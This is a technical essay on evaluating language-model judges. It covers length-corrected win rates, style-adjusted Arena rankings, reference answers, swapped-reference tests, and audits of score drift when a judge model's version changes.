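| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

The correction removed nearly all the benefit GPT-4 Turbo gained from longer answers and almost all the variation in Mixtral's scores. Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. Part of that gain may be genuine, because a detailed answer can contain useful material that a concise one leaves out.

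The correction also changed the ranking. An early GPT-4, whose answers were a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. A tuned Mistral model with answers 28% longer than the baseline's fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with some developers of open models exploiting the judge's preference for length.

A length correction can create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of *φ*, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's strength first, lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. The published method includes this penalty,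 but the correction still adds 8.5 points to the truncated answers' win rate. A sudden rise in very short answers is therefore a reason to read them.

Simply averaging the win rates on longer and shorter answers gives 55% in the worked example, almost the same as the regression. But the truncation attack raised the score calculated this way by 40.8 points, because a few good answers can make up half of the average.

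### Style-adjusted rankings on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of two anonymous models, uses a similar correction. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the site at the time, introduced it in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang add four style features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens, and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone,

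log-odds that the left answer wins = *s*ₗ − *s*ᵣ + *γz*

where *s*ₗ and *s*ᵣ are the strengths of the models on the left and right, *z* is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and *γ* is the effect of length on the vote. Dividing by the combined length makes the comparison relative. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this scale, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. The ranking then uses the strengths and leaves out the style terms.

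AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, whereas the Arena regression estimates one effect for all of them. The Arena regression can therefore use data from other models to estimate the length effect for a model that always writes long answers, provided that length affects votes for every model in the same way.

Length had the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The votes came from people, so a judge trained or selected to match voters may also learn their preference for longer answers.

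The list of features has since grown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the Arena method to emoji count and to sentiment, measured on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, adjusted for length, markdown and loading time in September 2025. The right features depend on who is judging, since loading time can affect a person waiting for an answer but not an LLM judge that receives finished text.

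### When quality needs length

The main objection to these corrections is that they also remove credit for quality that takes more words to express. In the worked example, the model won 70% of the comparisons when its answer was longer. Suppose those answers won because they explained each step, and length itself did not affect the judge's choices. Then 64% would be a fair result, but the regression would still lower it to 55.5%, because the wins, losses and lengths would be the same. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

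One reply is that the corrected score measures something different. Dubois and colleagues ask how the judge would have voted if the answers had been equally long, and they describe this as a simplifying assumption. At equal length, a model would lose some of the content its extra words carried, so the correction is meant to remove that advantage. This defence is fair if the evaluator wants to know how well models use a fixed number of words, but it doesn't help if the evaluator wants to know which answers are better as written.

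Another reply is that the correction works in practice. It raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an improvement is not quite conclusive (*p* = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues compared their scores with the ordinary Arena ranking, whose voters also favoured longer answers. The gain therefore suggests that the judge gave length more weight than people did, but it does not show that everything the correction removed was bias.

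Randomised tests would give a better answer, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang planned to run some. An evaluator can run a small one with padding pairs, which differ in length but not in useful content. Suppose a judge chooses the padded version 55% of the time when it is one standard deviation longer. The effect of length is then 0.2 in log-odds, far less than the regression's estimate of 0.63. Subtracting 0.2 where the model's answer was longer and adding 0.2 where it was shorter changes the group win rates from 70% and 40% to about 66% and 45%. The overall win rate becomes 61.5%, instead of the 55.5% obtained with the regression's estimate.

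Padding pairs can understate the effect of length, and so make the correction too small, because a judge that prefers longer answers may still penalise obvious filler. Less noticeable padding reduces this problem. If the judge is assessing correctness, an evaluator can also use pairs in which the correct answer is known, and compare the judge's accuracy when that answer is longer with its accuracy when it is shorter.

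## Independent reference answers

A judge sometimes cannot tell which answer is right, as when GPT-4 accepted a wrong total in the earlier bookshop problem. Swapping answers, stripping formatting and correcting for length do not help in such cases, but a reference answer can, because checking for a match is usually easier than solving the problem. The reference may itself contain errors or reflect preferences, depending on who wrote it and what the writer had seen.

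### Three kinds of independence

A reference can be independent of three things:

- **The candidates:** the writer has not seen the answers that the judge will compare.
- **The judge:** neither the judge nor a close relative, such as another version of the same model, wrote the reference.
- **The candidates' makers:** the reference does not come from a company or model family whose answers are in the evaluation.

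Zheng and colleagues showed why the writer of a reference answer should not see the candidates. They had GPT-4 judge two small models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how many of the 20 verdicts called a wrong answer correct. With the default prompt, 14 did. When the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading, 6 did, and in many cases its solution repeated a mistake from the candidates. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call, without the candidates, and then received its solution as the reference, only 3 did. The drop from 14 to 3 is hard to explain by chance, but 20 verdicts are too few to show that the separate call works better than solving the problem in the same prompt.

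People can also pick up errors from what they read first. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people whose choice differed from GPT-4's were willing to change it in 34% of cases after reading GPT-4's explanation. Some of those changes may have been corrections, but a person who writes a reference after reading the candidates or the verdict is no longer an independent source.

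GPT-4's references in the maths test were independent of the candidates but not of the judge. They helped because GPT-4 could solve these problems when the candidates' answers didn't mislead it. If a judge can't solve a problem, its reference will repeat its error. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The final price is 4% below the original, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the judge treats the two changes as cancelling out, its reference will be "the same price", and it will reject the correct answer, "4% lower", in favour of one with the same mistake. An order swap won't expose the error, because the judge will make the same choice in both orders.

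Errors in a judge's own reference answers favour models that resemble the judge. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and so do two other models. One is a relative of the judge and gives the same 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones. The other makes unrelated errors, so it is right on 64 of the questions the judge got right and 16 of those it got wrong. Graded against the judge's references, the relative scores 100 and the other model 64. A correct answer key would give both 80. Real relatives share only some of their errors, but a relative that shared half of the judge's 20 errors and still answered 80 questions correctly would lead by 80 to 64.

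### Telling the judge how to use a reference

A reference helps a judge more when the prompt explains how to use it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters as judges. They compared 1,385 pairs of answers with known human preferences, from five test sets including LLMBar and MT-Bench. GPT-4o wrote the references, and the researchers averaged each judge's accuracy over both answer orders.

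They wrote two prompts, RefEval and RefMatch. Under RefEval, the judge decides which answer follows the instruction better. It must check facts against the reference, consider what makes the reference a good answer, and discourage content that goes beyond it. Under RefMatch, the judge decides which answer is more similar to the reference, but must not count shared words or formatting if an answer fails to do what the user asked.

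| Prompt | Reference written by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LLMBar prompt | No reference | 72.3% |
| New prompt without a reference | No reference | 73.7% |
| LLMBar prompt with a reference | The judge itself | 73.3% |
| LLMBar prompt with a reference | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

RefEval's headline gain is 6.8 points over the basic prompt. The gain is 5.4 points over the new prompt without a reference, which is a fairer baseline because it shares most of RefEval's wording. With the older LLMBar prompt, which has few instructions on how to use a reference, replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added only 0.7 points.

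Weak judges gained the most from the references. Compared with the new prompt without a reference, RefEval raised Mistral 7B from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3 8B from 72.3% to 77.5%. Llama 3.1 70B rose only slightly, from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the better answer got the higher score in 67.8% of pairs without references and 73.6% with them.

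GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.6% when it used RefEval with references it had written itself, against 86.8% without a reference. A small gain is to be expected, since a judge's own reference gives it no new knowledge. RefMatch lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 84.6%, so asking a strong judge to look for similarity can be worse than letting it judge for itself.

References from weaker models improved the judge's accuracy less. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, accuracy on four of the test sets was 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 85.0% with references from Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and 83.4% with references from Tulu 2 7B. The baseline for all four sets is 83.2%, so Tulu 2 7B's references added only 0.2 points. The paper's text instead compares Tulu 2 7B's result with a baseline of 80.3%, which matches the judge's result on LLMBar's adversarial pairs alone.

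Shi, Liu and colleagues also tested references edited by a person. From the 319 adversarial LLMBar pairs, they picked 23 that GPT-4o had misjudged while using its own reference. One of the researchers then corrected those references without seeing the candidates or the human labels. GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, about five pairs. But another table in the paper gives 88.9% for what appears to be the same test with unedited references, which would make the change a small loss. The other three judges gained just under two points each. The result suggests that careful editing helps, but it is weak evidence about references in general, because the researchers chose pairs on which GPT-4o had room to improve.

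References also increased agreement among the 11 open judges. Two judges picked the same answer 81.4% of the time with RefEval, compared with 76.6% without a reference. A wrong reference shared by all the judges would also increase agreement, so this result is not by itself evidence of accuracy.

### References for long writing

A reference seems to matter even more for long texts, which have no single correct answer. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge Chinese and English writing on four tasks: filling in a missing passage (Cloze), revising a draft (Edit), writing from an outline (Expand) and writing from a short instruction (End2End). To check the judge, the researchers took 50 instructions per task and nine models' texts for each, and had 36 people with backgrounds in writing score the texts from 1 to 5. They then paired the texts and counted how often GPT-5.2's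 scores and the human scores favoured the same one.

| Judge's prompt | Cloze | Edit | Expand | End2End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| Without the scoring rubric | 76% | 74% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Without the reference, agreement on End2End fell by 36 points, to near the 50% expected from guessing. Every percentage is even, which would fit 50 pairs per task, one for each instruction. If so, agreement fell from 46 pairs to 28, far more than chance would explain. The true agreement rate without a reference could still be anywhere from about 42% to 69%.

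The effect is much larger than the 5.4 points in Shi, Liu and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because of how Feng, Wang and colleagues built their benchmark. They started with finished professional texts and worked backwards to an instruction for each. A short instruction leaves out much of what the original text contains, so the reference may show the judge what kind of piece the instruction was meant to produce. To test judging without a reference, they also just removed it from an existing prompt, whereas Shi, Liu and colleagues wrote a separate prompt. An evaluator with a good reference-free prompt might therefore lose less than 36 points.

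Most of these references were written by professional human writers. Feng, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, GLM-4.5-plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash respond to the instructions, and compared the results with the human texts without knowing which was which. In 10.5% of cases, the model's text was judged better and replaced the human one. The benchmark then ranked newer models from the same three companies, including GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, so about a tenth of the references were not independent of the companies whose models it ranked. Ranking the models again using only the items with human references would show whether this affected the rankings.

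### Self-preference and preference leakage

GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the models evaluated in that benchmark, so self-preference is a further concern. Zheng and colleagues point out that a controlled test of self-preference is difficult because an evaluator cannot easily rewrite one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

Preference leakage is a less direct bias than self-preference. It occurs when a judge favours a model trained on outputs from the judge or a related model. The trained model may have picked up the judge's phrasing, structure and mistakes. Leaving the judge's own answers out of an evaluation prevents self-preference but not preference leakage.

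Answers with known correctness make a cleaner test possible:

self-preference on wrong answers = share of its own wrong answers that the judge accepts − share of other models' wrong answers that it accepts

If a judge accepts 40% of its own wrong answers and 25% of other models' wrong answers, the 15-point difference could come from a bias toward its own style, or from missing knowledge that leads it to repeat its mistake when grading. Giving the judge a correct reference answer from another source helps separate the two. If the difference nearly disappears, missing knowledge was probably the cause, but if it stays at 15 points, style is more likely. The same comparison works for preference leakage if the judge's own wrong answers are replaced with those of a model trained on its outputs.

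The data for *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of LLM judges without human grounding, suit this test. They include answers to finance and accounting questions, and record whether each answer is correct and which model wrote it. An evaluator could also have the judge answer the questions itself, then compare how accurately it grades answers to the questions it got right and to those it got wrong.

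Preference leakage might have affected Shi, Liu and colleagues' training experiments. They first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate a set of references. The model then wrote five answers to each instruction, judged them itself, and learned to prefer the best to the worst. With references from DeepSeek-V3, the model scored 4.9 points higher on Arena-Hard if it saw the references while judging than if it didn't. With references from GPT-4o-mini, the difference was 16.6 points. GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, was the final judge on Arena-Hard, so a shared style could explain part of the 16.6-point difference.

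Other results from the same experiments count against that explanation. Without the second stage, imitating GPT-4o-mini's references gave a score of 40.7, slightly below the 42.2 from imitating DeepSeek-V3's. If GPT-4o simply favoured the style of a related model, we would expect the opposite. On AlpacaEval, judged by another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, the gains were 1.8 points with GPT-4o-mini's references and 5.6 with DeepSeek-V3's. A fairer check would be to repeat the Arena-Hard evaluation with a judge from a different company.

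### The swapped-reference test

Even a correct and independent reference helps little if the judge ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. The test replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and checked whether the judge graded answers against the new reference, as the prompt required.

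One question is about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell, an American actor. A judge that follows the swapped reference will accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". When asked to reason before its verdict, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and rejected the answer that matched it.

The test covered 13 judges and about 3,450 questions from four collections. In a random swap, the new reference was the answer to another question of the same type, such as a person's name for a person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The researchers kept only plausible swaps that all 13 judges considered wrong. GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to match each original and swapped reference, so both kinds of candidate had the same author. Each judge then graded both candidates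 against both references:

reference gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. With random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a gap of 48.7 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and its gap was at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections.

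The separate results for the two candidates show that judges with an accuracy near 50% are not simply guessing. The first four rows of the table show how four simple rules would score under a swapped reference. The remaining rows show the results of real judges on SciQ with random swaps.

| Judge | Correctly rejects the original answer | Correctly accepts the swapped answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
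| Follows the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows its own knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts an answer only if it fits both | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Accepts an answer if it fits either | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking version | 24.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on their own knowledge and disregard the reference. This describes Llama 3.3 70B fairly well, but GPT-4o did not disregard the reference. GPT-4o usually rejected the true answer because that answer did not match the reference, and rejected the false answer even though it did match. In effect, it accepted an answer only if the answer agreed with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. The small Qwen model accepted most answers that agreed with either.

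Three further results support the idea that the conflict with the judge's knowledge causes the failures. When the researchers used the judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, the gap on one collection of general questions was close to zero. Swapping in a famous person's name produced a larger gap than swapping in an obscure person's name. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. This last result is encouraging for evaluators who use references to bring a judge up to date, although the test covered only 452 questions of this kind.

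Plausible swaps caused smaller gaps than random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 13.2. Random swaps can be absurd, as with Bing Russell, and a judge may treat an absurd reference as a mistake in the data. Plausible swaps therefore better indicate how a judge will handle an unexpected but correct reference.

A larger model was not always better at following the reference. Models that reason before answering did better in these tests. The thinking version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ with random swaps, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Asking an ordinary model to reason had mixed results. Lee and colleagues tried four remedies on GPT-4o, with these average gaps over the four collections:

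| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Reasoning, majority of several verdicts | 41.1 | 5.7 |

The explicit instruction helped most with random swaps, and reasoning helped most with plausible ones. On random swaps, reasoning could lead GPT-4o to override the reference with its own knowledge. This happened in all 50 cases the researchers read in which it had graded correctly with the standard prompt but incorrectly after reasoning. Changing the wording to that of a grading prompt from an earlier study raised GPT-4o's gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 74.3 points, so an evaluator should run the test with the prompt that the evaluation will use.

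A small gap shows that the judge follows its references, which is desirable only if the references are right. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge given a reference should apply it, even if the judge would have answered differently without it. This is reasonable when the reference is newer than the judge's training data or when the question describes an invented situation. But if the references contain errors, a judge that follows them will reproduce those errors in its grades.

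A judge can also fail when the reference is correct. On SciQ, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 53.5% of the plausible wrong answers even though the prompt contained the right one, while GPT-4o accepted 1%. An evaluator should therefore test whether the judge rejects plausible wrong answers when given the original references, as well as whether it follows swapped references.

### Wrong references

The harm from a faulty answer key depends on whether its errors favour a particular model. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, the errors are random, and the judge always follows the reference. If the models' mistakes never match those in the key, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly will score 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%, and one that answers 80% correctly will score 76%. Both scores are too low, but the order is right and the difference shrinks only from 10 points to 9.5. Errors that one model shares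 with the key are much more damaging. In the earlier example, they gave two equally good models scores of 100 and 64.

To find doubtful references, an evaluator can have a strong model answer each question without seeing the reference, then ask a person to check the questions where the model's answer and the reference disagree. This can require a lot of checking. In Lee and colleagues' data, GPT-5's answer differed from the reference on 100 of 1,000 SciQ questions and on 351 of 1,000 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of general questions. Many of these differences may not be errors in the reference. For example, one question asks for a word that means the separation of church and state. The reference is "separationism", but many readers would also accept GPT-4o's answer, "secularism". The check also misses any error that the model and the reference share, so it works best with a model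 from a different family than the one that wrote the references.

### Several good answers

If a factual question has several acceptable answers, the reference should list them all. No list can cover every good reply to an open-ended request, and a single reference may lead the judge to penalise an equally good reply that takes a different approach. RefEval makes this more likely because it discourages content absent from the reference.

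One solution is to judge each pair several times, with a different reference each time, and take the majority verdict. Shi, Liu and colleagues tried this with references from up to five leading models. Average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five, so using more than three added little. Judging in both orders with three references takes six calls per pair.

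Putting three references into one prompt takes less compute but worked less well. On four of the test sets, judges reached 76.2% when judging by overall similarity to the three references and 74.8% when judging by the closest match to any one of them, compared with 77.0% for RefMatch with a single reference. The prompts differed in other ways too, but the extra references did not help enough to offset any confusion they caused.

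### Matching wording instead of content

A judge may also reward an answer for sounding like the reference. To test for this, an evaluator can pair a correct answer in different words with a wrong answer that copies the reference's wording:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | Venus is the hottest planet because its thick atmosphere traps heat. |
| Candidate A | It's Venus, since the dense air around it keeps warmth from escaping. |
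| Candidate B | Mercury is the hottest planet because its thick atmosphere traps heat. |

Candidate A is right, and candidate B is wrong even though it differs from the reference by only one word. A judge that picks B on pairs like this is comparing the answers' wording with the reference instead of checking their facts.

Shi, Liu and colleagues found that selecting training answers by wording alone worked worse than having the model judge them without a reference. In one version of the second training stage, they selected the best and worst answers with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases an answer shares with the reference. Llama 3 8B then scored 56.4 on AlpacaEval. It scored 67.5 when it judged its own answers without a reference, and 73.1 when it judged them with RefEval, which let it interpret the reference.

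### When to use a reference

For questions with a definite answer, the best reference is one that a knowledgeable person has written or checked without seeing the candidate answers. If only a model is available, it should be stronger than the judge and from a different family than both the judge and the models being judged. Such a model is hard to find when the judge is one of the strongest models, so human checking matters most in that case.

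A reference from a model weaker than the judge can still help. Mistral Nemo's references raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 1.8 points, but those of the smaller Tulu 2 7B raised it by only 0.2. It is better to omit the reference when the evaluation rewards originality, or when users' tastes differ so much that one example would be misleading. For other open-ended tasks, the evidence from *RAVEL* favours including a good human text. An evaluator should check whether references help, including those from weaker models, by running the judge with and without them on pairs with human labels, and keep them only if they raise its accuracy.

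## Revalidating a judge after a change

The order, style, length and reference tests measure a judge at one time. Their results may no longer apply after a developer releases a new model version, an evaluator rewrites the prompt, or new candidates write different answers. Scores from before and after such a change may not be comparable.

### What counts as a change

Changing any part of a judge, from its model to its parser, produces a different judge. A change in what the judge reads can matter just as much. An evaluator should check the judge again after a change to:

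- the model version, including a switch to a model from another company
- the prompt or the scoring rubric
- the decoding settings, such as temperature and the limit on output length
- the parser, including its rule for replies it cannot read
- the reference answers
- the kind of answers judged, such as a new task, a new language or a new candidate model

Parser changes are easy to overlook. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. The parser recorded a vote for answer A when it could not read a first-round reply, and kept the previous verdict when it could not read a later one. Accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points from the first round to the last, but the parser did not log which replies it had failed to read, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

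A judge can change even when its model name stays the same, because a company can point that name at a newer model without announcing it. A dated snapshot is safer, but the company still controls the software that runs it. For this reason, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) treats its results for dated GPT snapshots as descriptive. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can record a revision hash, which identifies the exact model files, and run those files again later.

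### Three ways the scores can change

Suppose a judge scores five research proposals, and its developer then releases a new version. These invented scores show three possible results:

| Proposal | Old version | Scale shifts | Ranking changes | Scores stop discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| R | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| S | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| T | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
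| Mean | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

If a change to the judge raises every score by one point, the order stays the same. The evaluator can recalibrate by subtracting one from each new score or by raising the acceptance threshold from 6 to 7.

If the ranking changes, the mean may stay at 6, so checking the average would not reveal the change. But an evaluator who selects the best two proposals would now choose T and Q instead of T and S. No adjustment that keeps higher old scores above lower ones can reproduce the new order, so the evaluator has to rescore the old proposals with the new judge or keep using the old judge.

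The mean score can rise by one point because the scale has shifted or because the new judge no longer distinguishes between answers. If the new judge gives five answers a 7 each, subtracting one point would only give them all a 6, so the evaluator should not put that judge into use.

Zhang and Yang describe all three failures with one formula:

*s* = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here *z* is the judge's assessment of a proposal on several criteria, *w* holds the weight of each criterion, *b* is an offset, and *g* is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A change in the relative weights can change the ranking, whereas a change in *b* only shifts the scale. Suppose one proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty, the first proposal ranks higher, 6.8 to 5.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the second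 ranks higher, 6.8 to 5.6. If *g* becomes almost flat, nearly every proposal gets the same score, even if the judge's assessments differ widely.

### Three version changes on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The number of parameters stayed the same within the Qwen and Mistral pairs but rose from 27 to 31 billion in the Gemma pair. The judges scored proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. The proposals, model files, prompt and temperature stayed fixed.

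Forty-eight of the proposals served as an anchor set, a fixed collection that the evaluator uses to retest the judge whenever it may have changed. Twelve were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. The other 300 formed a pool. The Qwen and Gemma comparisons below use 220 of them, and the Mistral comparison uses all 300.

| Version change | Mean shift, anchors | Mean shift, pool | Separation of sound and flawed anchors | Rank agreement, pool | Top 30% changed |
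|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% |

The shifts and separations are in standard deviations. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, roughly the share of pairs that both versions order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. In the invented example, the ranking change keeps seven of the ten pairs in the same order and reverses three, so tau is 0.4.

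Qwen's shift is about half a point on the original scale, so a model evaluated just after the switch would seem that much better than one evaluated just before it, even if their answers were equally good. Two of the three new versions were more lenient, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter.

Gemma's average shift on the pool was small and not clearly different from zero, but its scores for weak and strong proposals moved substantially in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the highest-rated third. These changes probably made it a better judge. It separated sound from flawed proposals far more clearly, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other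 five judges. A new version can therefore be more accurate and still give scores that are incompatible with the old ones.

The gaps may arise because the two versions know different things about a proposal's subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and it shrank more when the facts were irrelevant, so a difference in basic knowledge probably doesn't explain it. However, a language model had extracted the facts, and they covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had identified.

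### How Mistral's scores collapsed

Mistral 3.2 failed at turning its assessments into scores. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, but it still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal. When asked to list defects without scoring, it found more in flawed anchors than in sound ones.

Changing the temperature made little difference, but rewording the prompt at the same temperature cut the share of anchor proposals with the most common score from 90% to 65%. When the same two models scored 48 pieces of code, Mistral 3.2's most common score accounted for only 31% of them, though the model was still 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor. The collapse therefore depended on the combination of model, prompt and task, and an audit on code would have missed it.

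The finding that 59% of the top-30% selection changed is less reliable than the 93% figure. The top 30% of 300 proposals is 90. If 93% of the proposals share a score, at most 21 can score higher, so a tie-break must fill at least 69 of the 90 places. Choosing all 90 at random would replace about 70% of the old selection. Mistral 3.1 also changed 38% of its own selection when it scored the pool a second time. Figures in the appendix imply a total change of about 34% for Mistral instead of 59%, and about 52% for Gemma instead of 39%. Zhang and Yang do not explain these differences.

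### Limits of recalibration

Recalibration usually means fitting a formula that converts old scores into new ones. Zhang and Yang tried

new score ≈ *γ* × old score + *δ*

They fitted the formula on 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed this test for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, it turned a gap of 0.175 standard deviations into one of 0.201 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it widened the gap from 0.055 to 0.743. Gemma 3 had scored every anchor from 6 to 8, a range too narrow to estimate *γ* reliably.

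Fitting the formula on a random sample of ordinary proposals worked better for Qwen. With 40 proposals, it typically removed 76% of the average gap. For Gemma, even fitting on 80 proposals removed only 25%. Recalibration anchors should therefore cover the full range of quality and resemble the items in the real evaluation.

A formula that corrects the average may do little to correct individual scores. If two proposals scored 6 with the old judge and now score 5 and 8, any formula based on the old score alone will give them the same converted score. When the researchers fitted a straight line to the whole pool, it removed less than 8% of the variation across proposals in the gap between old and new scores, for both Qwen and Gemma.

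### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on the anchor set before the new version scores anything important. The evaluator asks three questions in order and stops at the first yes:

1. Do more than half of the new scores share one value, or are sound and flawed anchors less than 0.30 standard deviations apart? If so, withhold the new judge.
2. Do the two versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself when it scores the same items again? If so, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
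3. Do more than 10% of the anchors cross the acceptance threshold? If so, recalibrate.

The paper does not break down the 200 calls, but scoring 48 anchors twice with each version would take 192. Answering the ranking question requires a measure of repeat noise, which is why the repeats matter. About 24 anchors were enough to reproduce the diagnosis for judges that worked well, if the sample included both sound and flawed proposals. When the researchers chose eight anchors without regard to type, they could not calculate the separation in 62% of samples.

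The share of anchors that receive the most common score is a better guide for detecting a collapse than the separation. Mistral 3.2's separation was 0.24, close to the limit of 0.30, and only about half of the resampled anchor sets triggered the warning. It gave 90% of the anchors the same score, far above the limit of 50%.

The researchers then tried the audit on dated snapshots of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which they had not used to choose the thresholds. Scoring each of the 48 anchors three times with each version took 288 calls. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, with the mean score falling from 5.96 to 5.25. Sound and flawed anchors remained well separated, but 6 anchors (12.5%) crossed the acceptance threshold of 6. The audit's diagnosis was that the judge needed recalibration.

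A test on the pool supported this diagnosis but showed a larger change. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and 32.7% of the proposals fell on opposite sides of the threshold under the two versions. A conversion fitted on the anchors reduced that figure to 19.1%. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results. They had planned to compare which proposals were selected in the top 30%, but an order-preserving conversion cannot change that selection.

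DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller V4 Flash. The audit again recommended recalibration after a switch from Flash to Pro, but there was no test on the pool.

### Whether the audit fits its own data

Zhang and Yang formalised the thresholds after they had seen much of the data from the three open-weight pairs. They checked the 10% limit by leaving out one pair at a time, and any limit from 2% to 12% would have worked equally well on all three. But with so few pairs, this shows only that the exact limit made little difference to the existing results.

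The ranking question is a bigger problem. When each version scored the pool twice, Qwen 3.5's rank agreement with itself was 0.70 and Qwen 3.6's was 0.68. Their agreement with each other was 0.61, but it should have been close to the other two figures if the versions differed only through noise. The ranking therefore changed by more than noise, and the evaluator should rescore. Yet the researchers classify Qwen as mainly a scale shift and use it as evidence for recalibration. The rankings of the other two open-weight pairs also moved beyond repeat noise.

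Those of the GPT pair did too. On the anchors, the two versions had a rank agreement of 0.85 with each other, while their agreement with themselves was 0.89 and 0.92. Following the three questions literally would have meant rescoring, although the researchers count the recommendation to recalibrate as a success.

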